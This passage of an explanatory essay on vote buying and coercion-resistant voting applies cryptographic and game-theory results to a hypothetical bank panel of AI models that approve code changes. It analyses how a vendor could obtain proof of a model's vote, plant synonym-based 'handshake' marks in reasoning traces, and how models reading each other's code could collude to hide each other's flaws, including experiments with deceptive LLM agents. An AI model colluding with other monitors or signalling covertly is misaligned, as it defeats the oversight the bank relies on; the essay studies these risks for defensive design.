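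5. The authorities add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total.

Alice never picks a random number, so she has none to sell. Each authority proves to her that it described its shuffle truthfully, using a kind of proof that she could have forged with her own secret key. The proof convinces Alice because she knows she didn't forge it, but a buyer can't rule that out. The defence fails if she can show that she doesn't know her own key, for example because a device holds it for her.

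Evidence that can't convince a vote buyer can't convince a judge either, so if an authority lies to Alice about its shuffle, she can't prove it. Hirt and Sako therefore let her reject a limited number of authorities' shuffles without proof, and the election ignores the ones she rejects. A bank investigating a disputed approval would have the same difficulty unless it could decrypt the votes itself.

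A private channel can also make Alice's numbered stub from the residents' association safe. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called Selene, in which the board lists a number beside each vote, but Alice learns her own number only after the list is public. If Roofer A asks for it, she can pick any number beside his name and create false data to show that it is hers. She runs a small risk of picking the roofer's own number.

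### A lie the buyer cannot detect

The formal definitions describe this protection as the ability to disobey without the buyer noticing. In the version by Küsters and Truderung (2018), in *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols*, the buyer gives Alice a procedure, v, to follow. It could be "vote for Roofer A and keep the random number", or "forward every message to me and send whatever I reply". The system is coercion resistant if, for every v, there is another procedure, v′, that meets two conditions:

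- By following v′, Alice achieves her own goal, whatever the buyer does.
- Whichever procedure she follows, the buyer sees nothing that rules out the other.

Receipt-freeness is defined the same way, but with a weaker buyer who tells Alice which vote to cast and later examines whatever evidence she brings. For every way of casting that vote, including ways meant to leave evidence, she must be able to vote differently and bring evidence that looks the same to him.

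The second condition concerns only what is possible, so it can hold even if the buyer is 99% sure that Alice disobeyed. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses a probabilistic definition, which caps how well the buyer can tell obedience from evasion at some number δ. In the bribery formula, q1 − q0 is then at most δ, so the buyer must promise at least c/δ. If obeying costs Alice 10 and δ is 0.01, he must promise at least 1,000.

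However, the buyer may still expect to pay only 10 on average, as with the one-in-a-hundred evidence in the last section. A small δ is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, unless sellers doubt that he would pay the large sum he promises.

No system can hide what the result reveals. If Roofer A gets no votes, he knows that Alice didn't vote for him. Küsters and Truderung exclude such unlikely elections from their guarantee. Juels and colleagues instead define coercion resistance through a game. A coin toss decides whether Alice gives the buyer her real voting key and abstains, or gives him a fake key and votes. The buyer must guess which she did. The system is coercion-resistant if he guesses at most negligibly better than he would in an ideal system that showed him only the total.

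Even that ideal buyer can sometimes work out what a voter did. If he knows that the other hundred voters will all take part, he can infer from a total of 101 that Alice voted too. Juels and colleagues conclude that protection against coercion depends on how uncertain the buyer is about what the other voters will do.

A buyer may have little uncertainty about how each model on an AI panel voted. If the vendor has access to the same five models, it can test its change on them before submitting it and see how they vote. Once it can predict four of the votes, it can work out the fifth from a published tally. A secret prompt or randomness in the models' answers would make the predictions less reliable.

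Cryptographers have also had trouble defining coercion resistance and receipt-freeness. Haines and Smyth (2019), in *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, examined four prominent definitions, including the one by Juels and colleagues. They found three unsuitable, and the fourth required burdensome calculations to apply. Fraser, Quaglia and Smyth (2019), in *A critique of game-based definitions of receipt-freeness for voting*, found that two of three definitions were so weak that a scheme could satisfy them while revealing exactly how people voted. A claim that a voting system is "provably receipt-free" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition its designers used.

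### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues designed their 2005 system for voters who may have a buyer looking for their ballot on the public board. The roofer with the dummy code was a simplified example. The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Registration.** Alice receives a credential, a secret random value, through a channel the buyer can't tap, such as the post. The registrars publish an encrypted copy of it beside her name.
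2. **Voting.** Alice posts her encrypted vote together with her encrypted credential. She does so through an anonymous channel, so that the board doesn't show who posted the ballot.
3. **Evasion.** If the roofer demands her credential, she makes one up. He can cast a ballot with it and see that ballot on the board. Alice votes separately with the real one.
4. **Mixing.** The talliers pass the ballots through a mix network, a chain of servers that shuffles and re-encrypts them so that nobody can follow a particular ballot.
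5. **Counting.** The talliers compare the credential on each ballot with the published list, using a test that reveals only whether two encrypted values are equal. They discard ballots without a match and decrypt the votes on the rest.

Without the mixing, the roofer could watch the talliers throw out his ballot. He still learns how many ballots had invalid credentials, and if there was only one, he knows it was his. Juels and colleagues therefore want voters, officials or outsiders to post some spurious ballots so that his is not the only invalid one.

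The comparisons make large elections slow. With 1,000 voters, the talliers may need a million comparisons, and with 10,000 voters a hundred million. A panel of five models would need only 25, plus a few for the spurious ballots. In later designs, the work grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

The system's assumptions are harder for a panel to meet. Juels and colleagues assume that the registrars are honest, that voters keep no proof of which credential they received, and that the coercer doesn't constantly watch the voter or monitor her hard drive. But the contractor can read everything that enters or leaves its models, including any credential. At best, fake credentials would protect the models from the vendor only as long as the contractor stayed honest. The models would also have to lie convincingly to the vendor, and a bank may not want to train an oversight system to do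 that.

### Coercion at the last minute

People may struggle to store a secret credential, hide it and lie about it under pressure. Some designers therefore let people vote again instead, so that a free vote replaces a coerced one. A buyer can defeat this by staying with the voter until the polls close. Loki, a protocol that Giustolisi and colleagues published in 2024, was supposed to prevent this last-minute coercion without giving voters a credential in advance.

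Loki keeps a public record of encrypted ballots for each voter, and a trusted server adds decoys to it. With each new ballot, Alice includes an encrypted list of the positions of her earlier free ballots, which serves as a password. If the list is correct, the server treats the new ballot as free. If the roofer is beside her, she gives him a wrong list, and the server ignores his ballot and later adds a fresh copy of her last free vote.

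Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer can guess this password. Early in an election the record is short. If it holds three ballots, for example, there are at most eight possible lists. Once the coercer submits the right list, the server accepts the ballot as Alice's free choice. They supported their analysis with data from Estonian elections. They also found a way for a coercer to detect whether a voter had obeyed an order to abstain.

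They then proved more broadly that no protocol in a class that includes all the well-known designs can resist last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities share a secret beforehand. The authorities need to tell Alice's free ballots from those the coercer casts in her name, and without a prior secret, he can supply anything she could. Their repaired version, CR-Loki, brings back secret credentials. It counts votes more efficiently than Juels and colleagues' system and its descendants but requires more trust in the authorities.

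For the bank's panel, the secret would have to reach each model without the contractor seeing it. But the contractor writes the prompts, so in practice it is a coercer that is present throughout.

### Secret key changes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a different defence in 2019. In *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI), voters can secretly cancel the keys they use to sign their votes. A coordinator counts the votes but can't falsify the result.

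Each voter first registers a public key and pays a deposit. Anyone who has the voter's private key can claim the deposit, which discourages voters from sharing the key. During the voting period, voters post messages to a blockchain, encrypted so that only the coordinator can read them. The voter signs each message with their current key, and the message either casts a vote or replaces that key with a new one.

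After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages and processes them in order, skipping any with an invalid signature. It then publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules. The proof does not reveal the votes.

Suppose Alice has promised her vote to Roofer A but prefers Roofer B. She can post these three messages:

| Alice's message | What Roofer A can check | What the coordinator does |
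|---|---|---|
| Replace my old key with a new one | Only that someone posted an encrypted message | Makes the change |
| Vote for Roofer A, signed with the old key | The contents, because Alice reveals them to him | Skips the message, because the old key is no longer valid |
| Vote for Roofer B, signed with the new key | Only that someone posted an encrypted message | Counts the vote |

Alice can prove that she sent the second message, but not that it counted. To be sure it counted, the roofer would need to know that she hadn't sent the first one.

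Commenters on the proposal found ways around this. The first person to post could vote for Roofer A and then replace her key with an unusable one. No earlier message could have cancelled her vote, and she can't vote again, so she can prove her vote to the roofer by revealing both messages. If two later sellers do the same and a single unexplained message comes before their votes, it can have cancelled only one of those votes. A buyer who pays each seller half price is therefore sure to get at least one vote for the price of one.

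One reply suggested that voters' software could change everyone's key as soon as voting opens, making it hard for anyone to be first. Another commenter pointed out that reclaiming the deposit might also create a receipt, because a public withdrawal using the original key would show that the voter had never replaced it. Secure hardware can also restore receipts if it holds the key and prevents it from being changed.

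A dishonest coordinator can read every vote and tell the buyer who kept their promise. It can't forge votes, because it doesn't have the voters' signing keys. It also can't leave votes out or miscount them, because the messages are public and the proof would fail. The proposal is designed so that a dishonest coordinator can break only the protection against collusion. But the coordinator is the only party able to decrypt the votes, so it could also refuse to finish the count.

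If one contractor runs all five models, MACI adds little, because the contractor sees the votes before its software encrypts them. MACI would suit a panel of five separate firms, each running one model, with the bank as coordinator. A firm could still sell its model's vote to the vendor, but it would struggle to prove that the vote had counted.

### Votes that open later

One commenter suggested that, instead of relying on MACI's coordinator, voters keep part of their keys secret until the election ends and then publish it, so that everyone can check the messages at once. This resembles *commit-reveal*, a common procedure in which votes stay hidden until everyone has voted.

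In the commit stage, each voter hashes their vote together with a random number and posts the result. The hash fixes the vote without showing it. Without the random number, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. In the reveal stage, voters publish their votes and random numbers, and everyone checks them against the hashes.

Commit-reveal keeps votes independent because voters can't copy or react to each other's votes during the commit stage, or change their own afterwards. On the bank's panel, it would stop the fifth model from joining a majority that had already formed.

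But the reveal gives the buyer a receipt for every vote. Someone replying to the commenter noted that all such schemes fail if the briber is "a little more patient". A seller can also prove her vote before the reveal, by privately giving the buyer her vote and random number as soon as she has posted the hash.

The bank could keep the benefits of the first stage and skip the second by adding up the encrypted votes and decrypting only the total. In Keeler and Smyth's example, a second voter chooses candidate 1 and posts (20, 11). Multiplying this by Alice's (10, 12), and again keeping only remainders, gives (16, 17), which decrypts to 3, the sum of the two votes. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the sum is the number of approvals. This avoids publishing individual votes, but voters can still sell their random numbers unless someone else creates the encrypted votes for them, as in Hirt and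 Sako's scheme.

### Replacing the coordinator with a program

MACI's designers could divide the coordinator's key among a committee so that no single member could read the votes. Interfold, a protocol Buterin endorsed in 2026, relies on such a committee, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. If too few members are honest, the protocol loses its protection against coercion and may not produce a result. Buterin calls this dependence unavoidable with current technology.

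In June 2026, Buterin argued in *Obfuscation* that program obfuscation could eventually replace the committee. This technique turns a program into an encrypted version that anyone can run, which gives the same outputs as the original but hides how it works. An obfuscated vote-counting program could therefore contain the decryption key and release only the result, so no person would need to hold the key.

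The program would still need a blockchain, because anyone could copy it and run it repeatedly. The roofer could run it once with Alice's vote and once without it, and compare the totals. To prevent this, the program would have to accept only the final list of votes recorded on the blockchain.

Researchers showed in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible, because a program's code always reveals something that its outputs don't. They turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers now know how to achieve this under reasonable assumptions, but Buterin describes the running time as "literally galactic". It grows faster than the tenth power of a security setting that is usually at least 100, which means more than 10²⁰ steps.

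A month later, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) described a faster method called diamond iO. It relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible, though Buterin thinks a few more optimisations might make it practical for some uses. Buterin's June essay suggests that many applications could tolerate a program that took a day to run on a powerful graphics processor. Elections might be able to wait that long, but a panel that reviews code all day could not wait a day for each verdict.

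### Ballots that identify the voter

Even a perfect counting program can't protect voters if its output includes their completed ballots. A buyer can tell a seller to mark a particular pattern of choices, then look for that pattern in the output. This is *pattern voting*, the "Italian attack" mentioned earlier, which Jamroga and colleagues also call a "signature" attack.

Ranked ballots can let a buyer identify individual votes. If voters rank ten candidates, a buyer can demand first place for a favourite and use the order of the other nine as an identifying mark. There are 362,880 possible orders, enough to give every voter in a sizeable city their own. Write-in votes are worse because, as Juels and colleagues note, a coercer can make voters write in random strings, which both proves obedience and wastes the vote. Hirt and Sako conclude that any receipt-free system must restrict voters to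 a fixed set of choices.

A simple ballot can also expose voters if a candidate gets very few votes. Suppose the buyer wants A to beat B, and orders B's supporters to vote for a hopeless candidate, X. They may obey for fear that X will get no votes, which would show that they had disobeyed. Jamroga and colleagues point out that this takes votes from B even though X can't win.

Jamroga and colleagues' remedy is to open only some of the ballots. Officials decrypt ballots in random order until they are confident enough about who won, and leave the rest sealed. A voter who disobeyed a buyer can then claim that the ballot the buyer is looking for is still sealed. Jamroga and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving votes uncounted is undemocratic, but reply that every ballot has the same chance of being in the sample. The method protects voters best when the winner has a large lead, because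 officials must open more ballots in a close race.

Opening only some of the votes helps little when there are only five. To be certain of a majority, the bank would have to open at least three, leaving at most two sealed. Publishing only whether the change passed is simpler for a small panel.

Contractors may also want to publish other details, such as scores explaining each verdict. Replacing free-text explanations with a form would remove the odd words that can identify a model's vote, but the scores can identify it too. A form with six scores from 1 to 10 has a million possible combinations, and the vendor could ask for any of them.

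## What a program can prove about its own decisions

The defences in the last section work because Alice can tell the roofer one thing and do another. She can give him a fake credential or show him a message she has already cancelled, and he can't read her thoughts or make her cast the same vote again.

A program that votes has less privacy than a human voter. Whoever controls the machine can copy the program, record all its inputs and outputs, and run it again on the same inputs. On the bank's panel, the contractor controls the machine. Whether the vendor can get a receipt therefore depends more on what the contractor can prove about a model than on whether the model can lie.

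### Three ways to prove what a model did

The method that takes the least computation is *attestation*. Some processors have a sealed area, or enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip can sign a statement that a particular program ran in the enclave and produced a particular output, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. If the contractor runs a panel member this way, and the statement covers the model and its prompt, the vendor can verify that this model approved this change. But the vendor has to trust the chip. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, notes that researchers have found several serious flaws in SGX, Intel's widely used enclave, and that Intel later patched them.

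A large model can run in sealed hardware with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. For the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1–3% with a careful set-up and 30–40% with stock software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so the lower figure comes from a company with an interest in the technology.

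A *proof of inference* relies on cryptography instead of trust in a chip. The contractor first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The commitment is a short string that binds the contractor to those weights without revealing them. For each reply, the contractor then computes a proof that those weights produce that reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

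Such proofs need exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware or with how many requests the machine handles at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and proves what the converted version does. On one graphics processor, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and a request of this size costs about 6.4 cents. Across the models and lengths tested, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens.

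The converted model's top choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so the two might vote differently on a close case. The bank would have to put the converted version on the panel and evaluate it separately from the original.

Sable's proofs also reveal some of the numbers inside the computation. If the weights are secret, about 20,000 proofs would leak them. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which avoids this leak by using *zero-knowledge* proofs. These reveal nothing beyond the statement they prove. Anthropic's main example is a user who wants to know that a reply came from the advertised model. According to Solberg, FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype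 for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only a single token, which may be all that someone buying a yes-or-no vote needs.

The zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights but reveals its reply, so a proof that a given model answered "approve" is a perfect receipt. The contractor could use the same mathematics to prove only that at least three of the five models approved, as MACI's coordinator proves its count. But the contractor could then make a second proof for the vendor that reveals more.

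Lighter methods need far less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its protocol with zkLLM, an earlier system that needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The new protocol commits to the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network for the client to check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its prover adds just under 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model.

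A vendor may be satisfied with a less rigorous check. Suppose a contractor's employee could fake the evidence one time in ten. By the formula for weak evidence, if a vote would leave the employee 10 worse off, the vendor would have to pay 11.11 for it on average.

The third method is to run the model again. If the model is open and the vendor knows the prompt, the settings and the random numbers, the vendor can repeat the run with about as much computation as the original. Rounding is again the obstacle. Solberg points out that one changed token alters every token after it, so a repeated run proves something only if the computation is deterministic. The TOPLOC system avoids this problem by storing a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which a checker with the same model can compare approximately with its own.

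None of these methods alone shows that the run produced the official vote. The contractor could show the vendor one run and take the panel's vote from another. The vendor needs something that ties the proof to the official vote, but unfortunately the bank wants the same thing for its audits.

The bank also has to check how the contractor picks the random numbers. Suppose a model approves a bad change 5% of the time. An employee who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval, and that approval comes with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers partly from a value the client supplies, but FlashProve doesn't check the random numbers.

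### Selling a vote that nobody can see

Attestation can also defeat a secret ballot among people, as Philip Daian and colleagues argued in *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 post on the blog Hacking Distributed.

Suppose Alice belongs to a DAO and needs a secret key to sign her votes. She lets a program in an enclave create and keep the key. The program signs her ordinary payments whenever she asks, but in this one vote it will sign only a yes. Attestation shows a vote buyer which program holds the key. Alice has never seen the key, so she can't secretly vote no. The buyer's own program also runs in an enclave, and proves to Alice that it will pay her.

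The buyer doesn't need to see Alice's ballot, because the enclave limits which ballots she can produce. Encryption and shuffling don't prevent this, since they only hide a ballot once it exists. Coercion-resistant systems usually assume that a trusted party helps create the voters' keys, but public blockchains let people create their own, so an enclave can create the keys for them.

A *Dark DAO* is a cartel that buys votes in this way. Because it keeps its records inside enclaves, possibly nobody, not even its founder, knows how many votes it controls or how much money its backers have pledged. It can stay dormant until it has enough votes to win, so failed attempts may never become public. Someone could even run a Dark DAO for the side they oppose, to discredit that side's victory.

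Daian and colleagues built a simpler vote-buying contract, in which sellers lock up their coins until the vote is over. They also described how the enclave version would work, but doubted that Intel would license it for its hardware. Five years later, *DAO Decentralization* (2023) provided working code for the wallets and the Dark DAO contracts. It describes the immediate risk as small, because a Dark DAO is effective only where voting power is widely spread, and in most DAOs it isn't.

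On the bank's panel, the contractor could do what Alice does by loading an enclave with a program that always approves the vendor's changes. The vendor could check the attestation, but so could the bank, which would see that the wrong program was running. A corrupt contractor would have to put the bias somewhere the bank doesn't check. For example, if the attestation identified the model but left out the prompt, the contractor could change the prompt and show it to the vendor privately.

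### Proving that a voter is free to lie

Kelkar and colleagues call a key like Alice's *encumbered* because its use comes with conditions. A proof that she knows the key doesn't help, since she and the enclave can produce it together. The researchers instead propose a *proof of complete knowledge*, which succeeds only if the unencrypted key has been somewhere the prover could have read it. If Alice could have copied the key, she could vote with it outside the enclave, so the buyer no longer has a guarantee of how she will vote.

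They built two versions. In the first, an enclave program reveals the key to its owner and attests that it has done so. In the second, the prover has to solve a puzzle within a time limit by trying an enormous number of inputs, which together reveal the key. An enclave is too slow for this, while a Bitcoin-mining machine is fast enough and accepts only unencrypted inputs. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) makes the prover do the steps one after another, which requires far fewer steps and might let people use ordinary computers.

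Complete knowledge can restore protection in systems where voters may vote again or secretly change their keys, as in MACI. It doesn't fully protect systems that rely on fake credentials, because an enclave can still reveal to the buyer which credential is real. Kelkar and colleagues leave that problem open.

A more basic difficulty for an AI voter is that the proof, as Kelkar and colleagues say, shows only that *some* entity could read the key. They consider this enough for people, because the key that signs a vote usually controls the voter's money as well, and few people would give a stranger control of their money in return for a bribe. A model on the bank's panel has no money to protect and no machine of its own, so the contractor can read anything the model can. The proof would show that the contractor is free to sign any vote, but not whether the model is free to do anything.

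The bank would not want such a proof either. It wants an encumbered key, one that signs only what the approved model decided when given the approved prompt. If the contractor has complete knowledge of the key, it can overrule the model and sign the opposite decision. That freedom protects a human voter, but on this panel it allows the tampering that the bank is trying to prevent. A single key therefore cannot provide both the voter's freedom and the bank's protection.

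The remaining option is to prevent anyone from proving how an individual model voted. Kelkar and colleagues mention putting everything a voter does into one enclave program, which they say would work in theory but would greatly increase the amount of code that people have to trust. For the bank, all five models could run in one enclave, which would count their votes, attest to the result and delete everything else. The enclave would have to choose the random numbers itself, because otherwise the contractor could repeat the run outside it. The bank would also lose the individual votes, which are its best means of finding out which model is unreliable.

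### The reasoning trace as a receipt

A signed vote shows what a model did, while a reasoning trace shows only what it wrote beforehand. A model can write a page of objections and then approve, or give reasons that aren't the real ones, as in the research that Wang cites. Attestation can show that the model wrote the trace, but not that the trace explains the vote.

The vendor would care about the real reasons for a decision only if it wanted to avoid paying for approvals it would have got anyway. An accurate trace would show whether the offer changed the decision, but the vendor cannot tell an accurate trace from a misleading one.

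The trace is more useful to the vendor for identifying who cast a vote. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) separates decision rules that respond to how another player behaves from rules that respond to features of its text that do not affect behaviour, such as its style or a "keyword handshake". When running a tournament, Glass had to ban secret handshakes.

A handshake in a rationale is pattern voting in prose, and it doesn't require an odd word. The vendor could ask a model to choose between two synonyms at 20 places in its text. That gives about a million combinations, and a reader who doesn't know the list would see ordinary prose. Researchers would have to test whether a model would follow such a list in response to a comment in the code, and keep to it through a long technical argument.

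The mark alone identifies the writer but not the vote. If the contractor publishes the rationales without the verdicts, a model could use the agreed words and still vote no. The vendor has a complete receipt only when the text and the verdict appear together. If another model paraphrased the rationales, it would remove the synonyms but might preserve a mark in the order of the arguments.

### Programs that read each other's code

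The trade between two panel members, in which each approves the other's code, doesn't need a receipt after the vote if each can read the other's program before it. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the early 2000s, usually in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

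| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

On the panel, cooperating could mean approving the other model's flawed code, and defecting could mean reporting it. Defecting earns a player one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 0 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as collusion, because a bank that has two models check each other relies on them to defect.

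Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the result can change if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called a stable pair like this a *program equilibrium*. Renaming a variable in one of the programs is enough to end the cooperation, because the two are then no longer identical.

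A sturdier program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all mathematical proofs up to a set length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system doesn't prove false statements. Against a program that always defects, the search fails, so DupocBot defects too.

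The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S itself.

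Let S be "both copies cooperate". If S has a short enough proof, each copy's search will find it and both will cooperate, so S will be true. The system can prove this conditional claim, so it can prove S. The searches then succeed and both copies cooperate.

### Collusion with a partial view

Real models seldom have this much information about one another. A model may have only the name of the company that made the other, which is also its own, or the other's answers to some questions. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program probabilities for which program it faces, instead of its opponent's code. Each program has a caution level, such as 0.8, and cooperates only if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with is at least that high.

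They also prove that this information changes nothing if both players have *undetectable deviations*, meaning that each can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player likes. The stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices between programs) are then those of the ordinary game, so both players defect. The condition closely resembles Küsters and Truderung's definition of coercion resistance. In both cases a promise is worthless because its maker can break it without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. A model that has passed a set of tests can still act differently on any input outside the set, so the tests deter bad behaviour only if the model can't distinguish them from real use.

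The researchers chose eight short programs for their experiments, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DupocBot. They worked out how each program would play against each of the others and had a computer check the results. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. When the programs could read each other's code in full, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no population settled into it.

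Transparency ranged from 0 to 1, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with information based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more information. The threshold was only 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5, while programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

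At the 0.5 level, similar code supported cooperation even better than similar behaviour did, and the threshold fell to 0.07. If the same held for language models, a panel of five copies of one model would be more prone to collusion than a panel of models from five developers. But the programs in the study are a few lines long, and nobody knows where a pair of language models would fall on this scale. The results also partly assume one answer to an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs must be. Under the other possible answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but without a single clean threshold. Nobody has proved that more transparency always means more cooperation.

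### Language models in the same games

Language models can at least read code well enough to play open-source games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 84.2% of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, and stronger models have come out since.

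They then had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone (the cooperative type), and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more exploitation and wrote more misleading code, but earned little more than their opponents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could take hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers displaced both, so being able to read the opponent's code didn't reliably produce cooperation.

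Formal code isn't necessary either. In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in plain English, and one player, the dictator, decides whether to share a sum of money or take it all. A language model reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's rule. Of nine strategies, the winner was "share with those who would share with me". Always taking everything came last, just below always sharing. At the stakes Glass used, receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost, so a document that others would recognise as cooperative was profitable.

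But the players in this game can't break their word, because the judge always applies the document as written. A real model could publish a fair policy and ignore it. Another model would need evidence that the policy actually ran before relying on it, and attestation could provide that evidence.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think this kind of openness is good for safety because two companies' agents could use it to reach a deal that neither would otherwise trust, and auditors could inspect the code. A pact between the agents to hide each other's bugs looks the same as that deal in the payoff table. Which of the two the transparency supports depends on whether the agents' principals want them to cooperate.

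Two colluding programs also differ from a vendor and a panel member because each program rewards the other through its own move in the game and needs nothing from outside. A vendor has no vote on the panel, so it has to offer something else that the panel member values, which may be impossible when that member is a model. These experiments therefore don't show that a vendor could buy a model's vote. The nearest equivalent is the Dark DAO, where the buyer's program and the seller's wallet check each other's code before either commits, but the money goes to the person who owns the wallet.

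## Evidence from elections, committees and token votes

Many countries have changed how they vote so that a vote buyer can no longer check how someone voted. Researchers have compared elections before and after the change to find out how much bribery depended on that proof. People who buy and sell votes rarely keep records, so most of these studies infer bribery from indirect evidence, such as turnout or land prices.

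### Turnout after the US ballot reforms

In 1889, as US states began to adopt the secret ballot, the legal scholar John Wigmore predicted that bribery would soon disappear because a buyer would have only the seller's word for how he had voted. In a passage that Heckelman quotes in *The secret ballot protects the incumbency advantage*, Wigmore added that the seller might have taken three times as much money from the other side.

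Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, tested indirectly whether ballot secrecy ended vote buying. Voting takes time and a single vote almost never decides an election, so some people will go to the polls only if a party pays them. If secrecy ended the payments, those people should have stopped voting. Heckelman found that the secret ballot accounted for a 7-percentage-point fall in turnout in governors' elections, after allowing for other electoral laws.

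But turnout may instead have fallen because some voters found one design of secret ballot too hard to fill in. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) covers elections for governor from 1870 to 1910 and distinguishes two designs. "Office bloc" ballots grouped candidates by office, so voters had to find their choice for each one. "Party column" ballots listed each party's candidates together. Turnout fell in states that introduced office-bloc ballots, but not in those that introduced party-column ballots. Both designs were secret, so if the end of bribery had caused the fall, turnout should have dropped under both.

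The turnout figures are unreliable. Ferlenga and Knight, in *Vote Early and Vote Often*, found that turnout in US counties fell when the nearest neighbouring state started voting on the same day. This suggests that some people had been voting in both states. A reform that made double voting harder would also lower recorded turnout, even if every honest voter still voted.

A real fall in turnout doesn't prove that bribery stopped either, because paying people to stay at home also lowers turnout. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, studied New York's turnout from 1870 to 1916 alongside newspaper stories about its elections. After the state introduced the secret ballot, reports of parties paying for votes gave way to reports of parties paying opponents to stay at home. The parties had switched to buying something they could still check. Newspapers often favoured one party,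 so their stories are not a reliable measure of how many bribes were paid, but bias doesn't easily explain why they started describing a different kind of bribe. Cox and Kousser concluded that neither the new voting rules nor changes in voters' behaviour could on their own explain the turnout figures.

The bank's panel could have a similar problem. A vendor that can't get a strict model to vote yes might stop it from voting at all, for example with a submission so long that the model never finishes its review. The missing vote helps the vendor if the contractor decides by the majority of votes received, but not if a change always needs three approvals.

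### Landlords and their workers in Chile

Chile provides better evidence, because its secret ballot should have mattered much more in some places than in others. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes how, before 1958, each party issued its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. In the countryside, landlords registered their workers, taught them to sign their names (only literate people could register) and went with them to the polls. A law of May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot.

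Landlords controlled these votes mainly through threats. Many of their workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on the estate and were usually better off there than elsewhere. Suppose that losing his place would be three times as bad for a worker as voting against the party he prefers. If the landlord can see how he votes, the threat of dismissal is enough, and the landlord pays nothing extra. The threat works even with incomplete evidence, as long as the landlord catches a disobedient worker more than one time in three. Baland and Robinson argue that this made it cheaper for parties to buy votes in bulk from landlords than one at a time from independent farmers.

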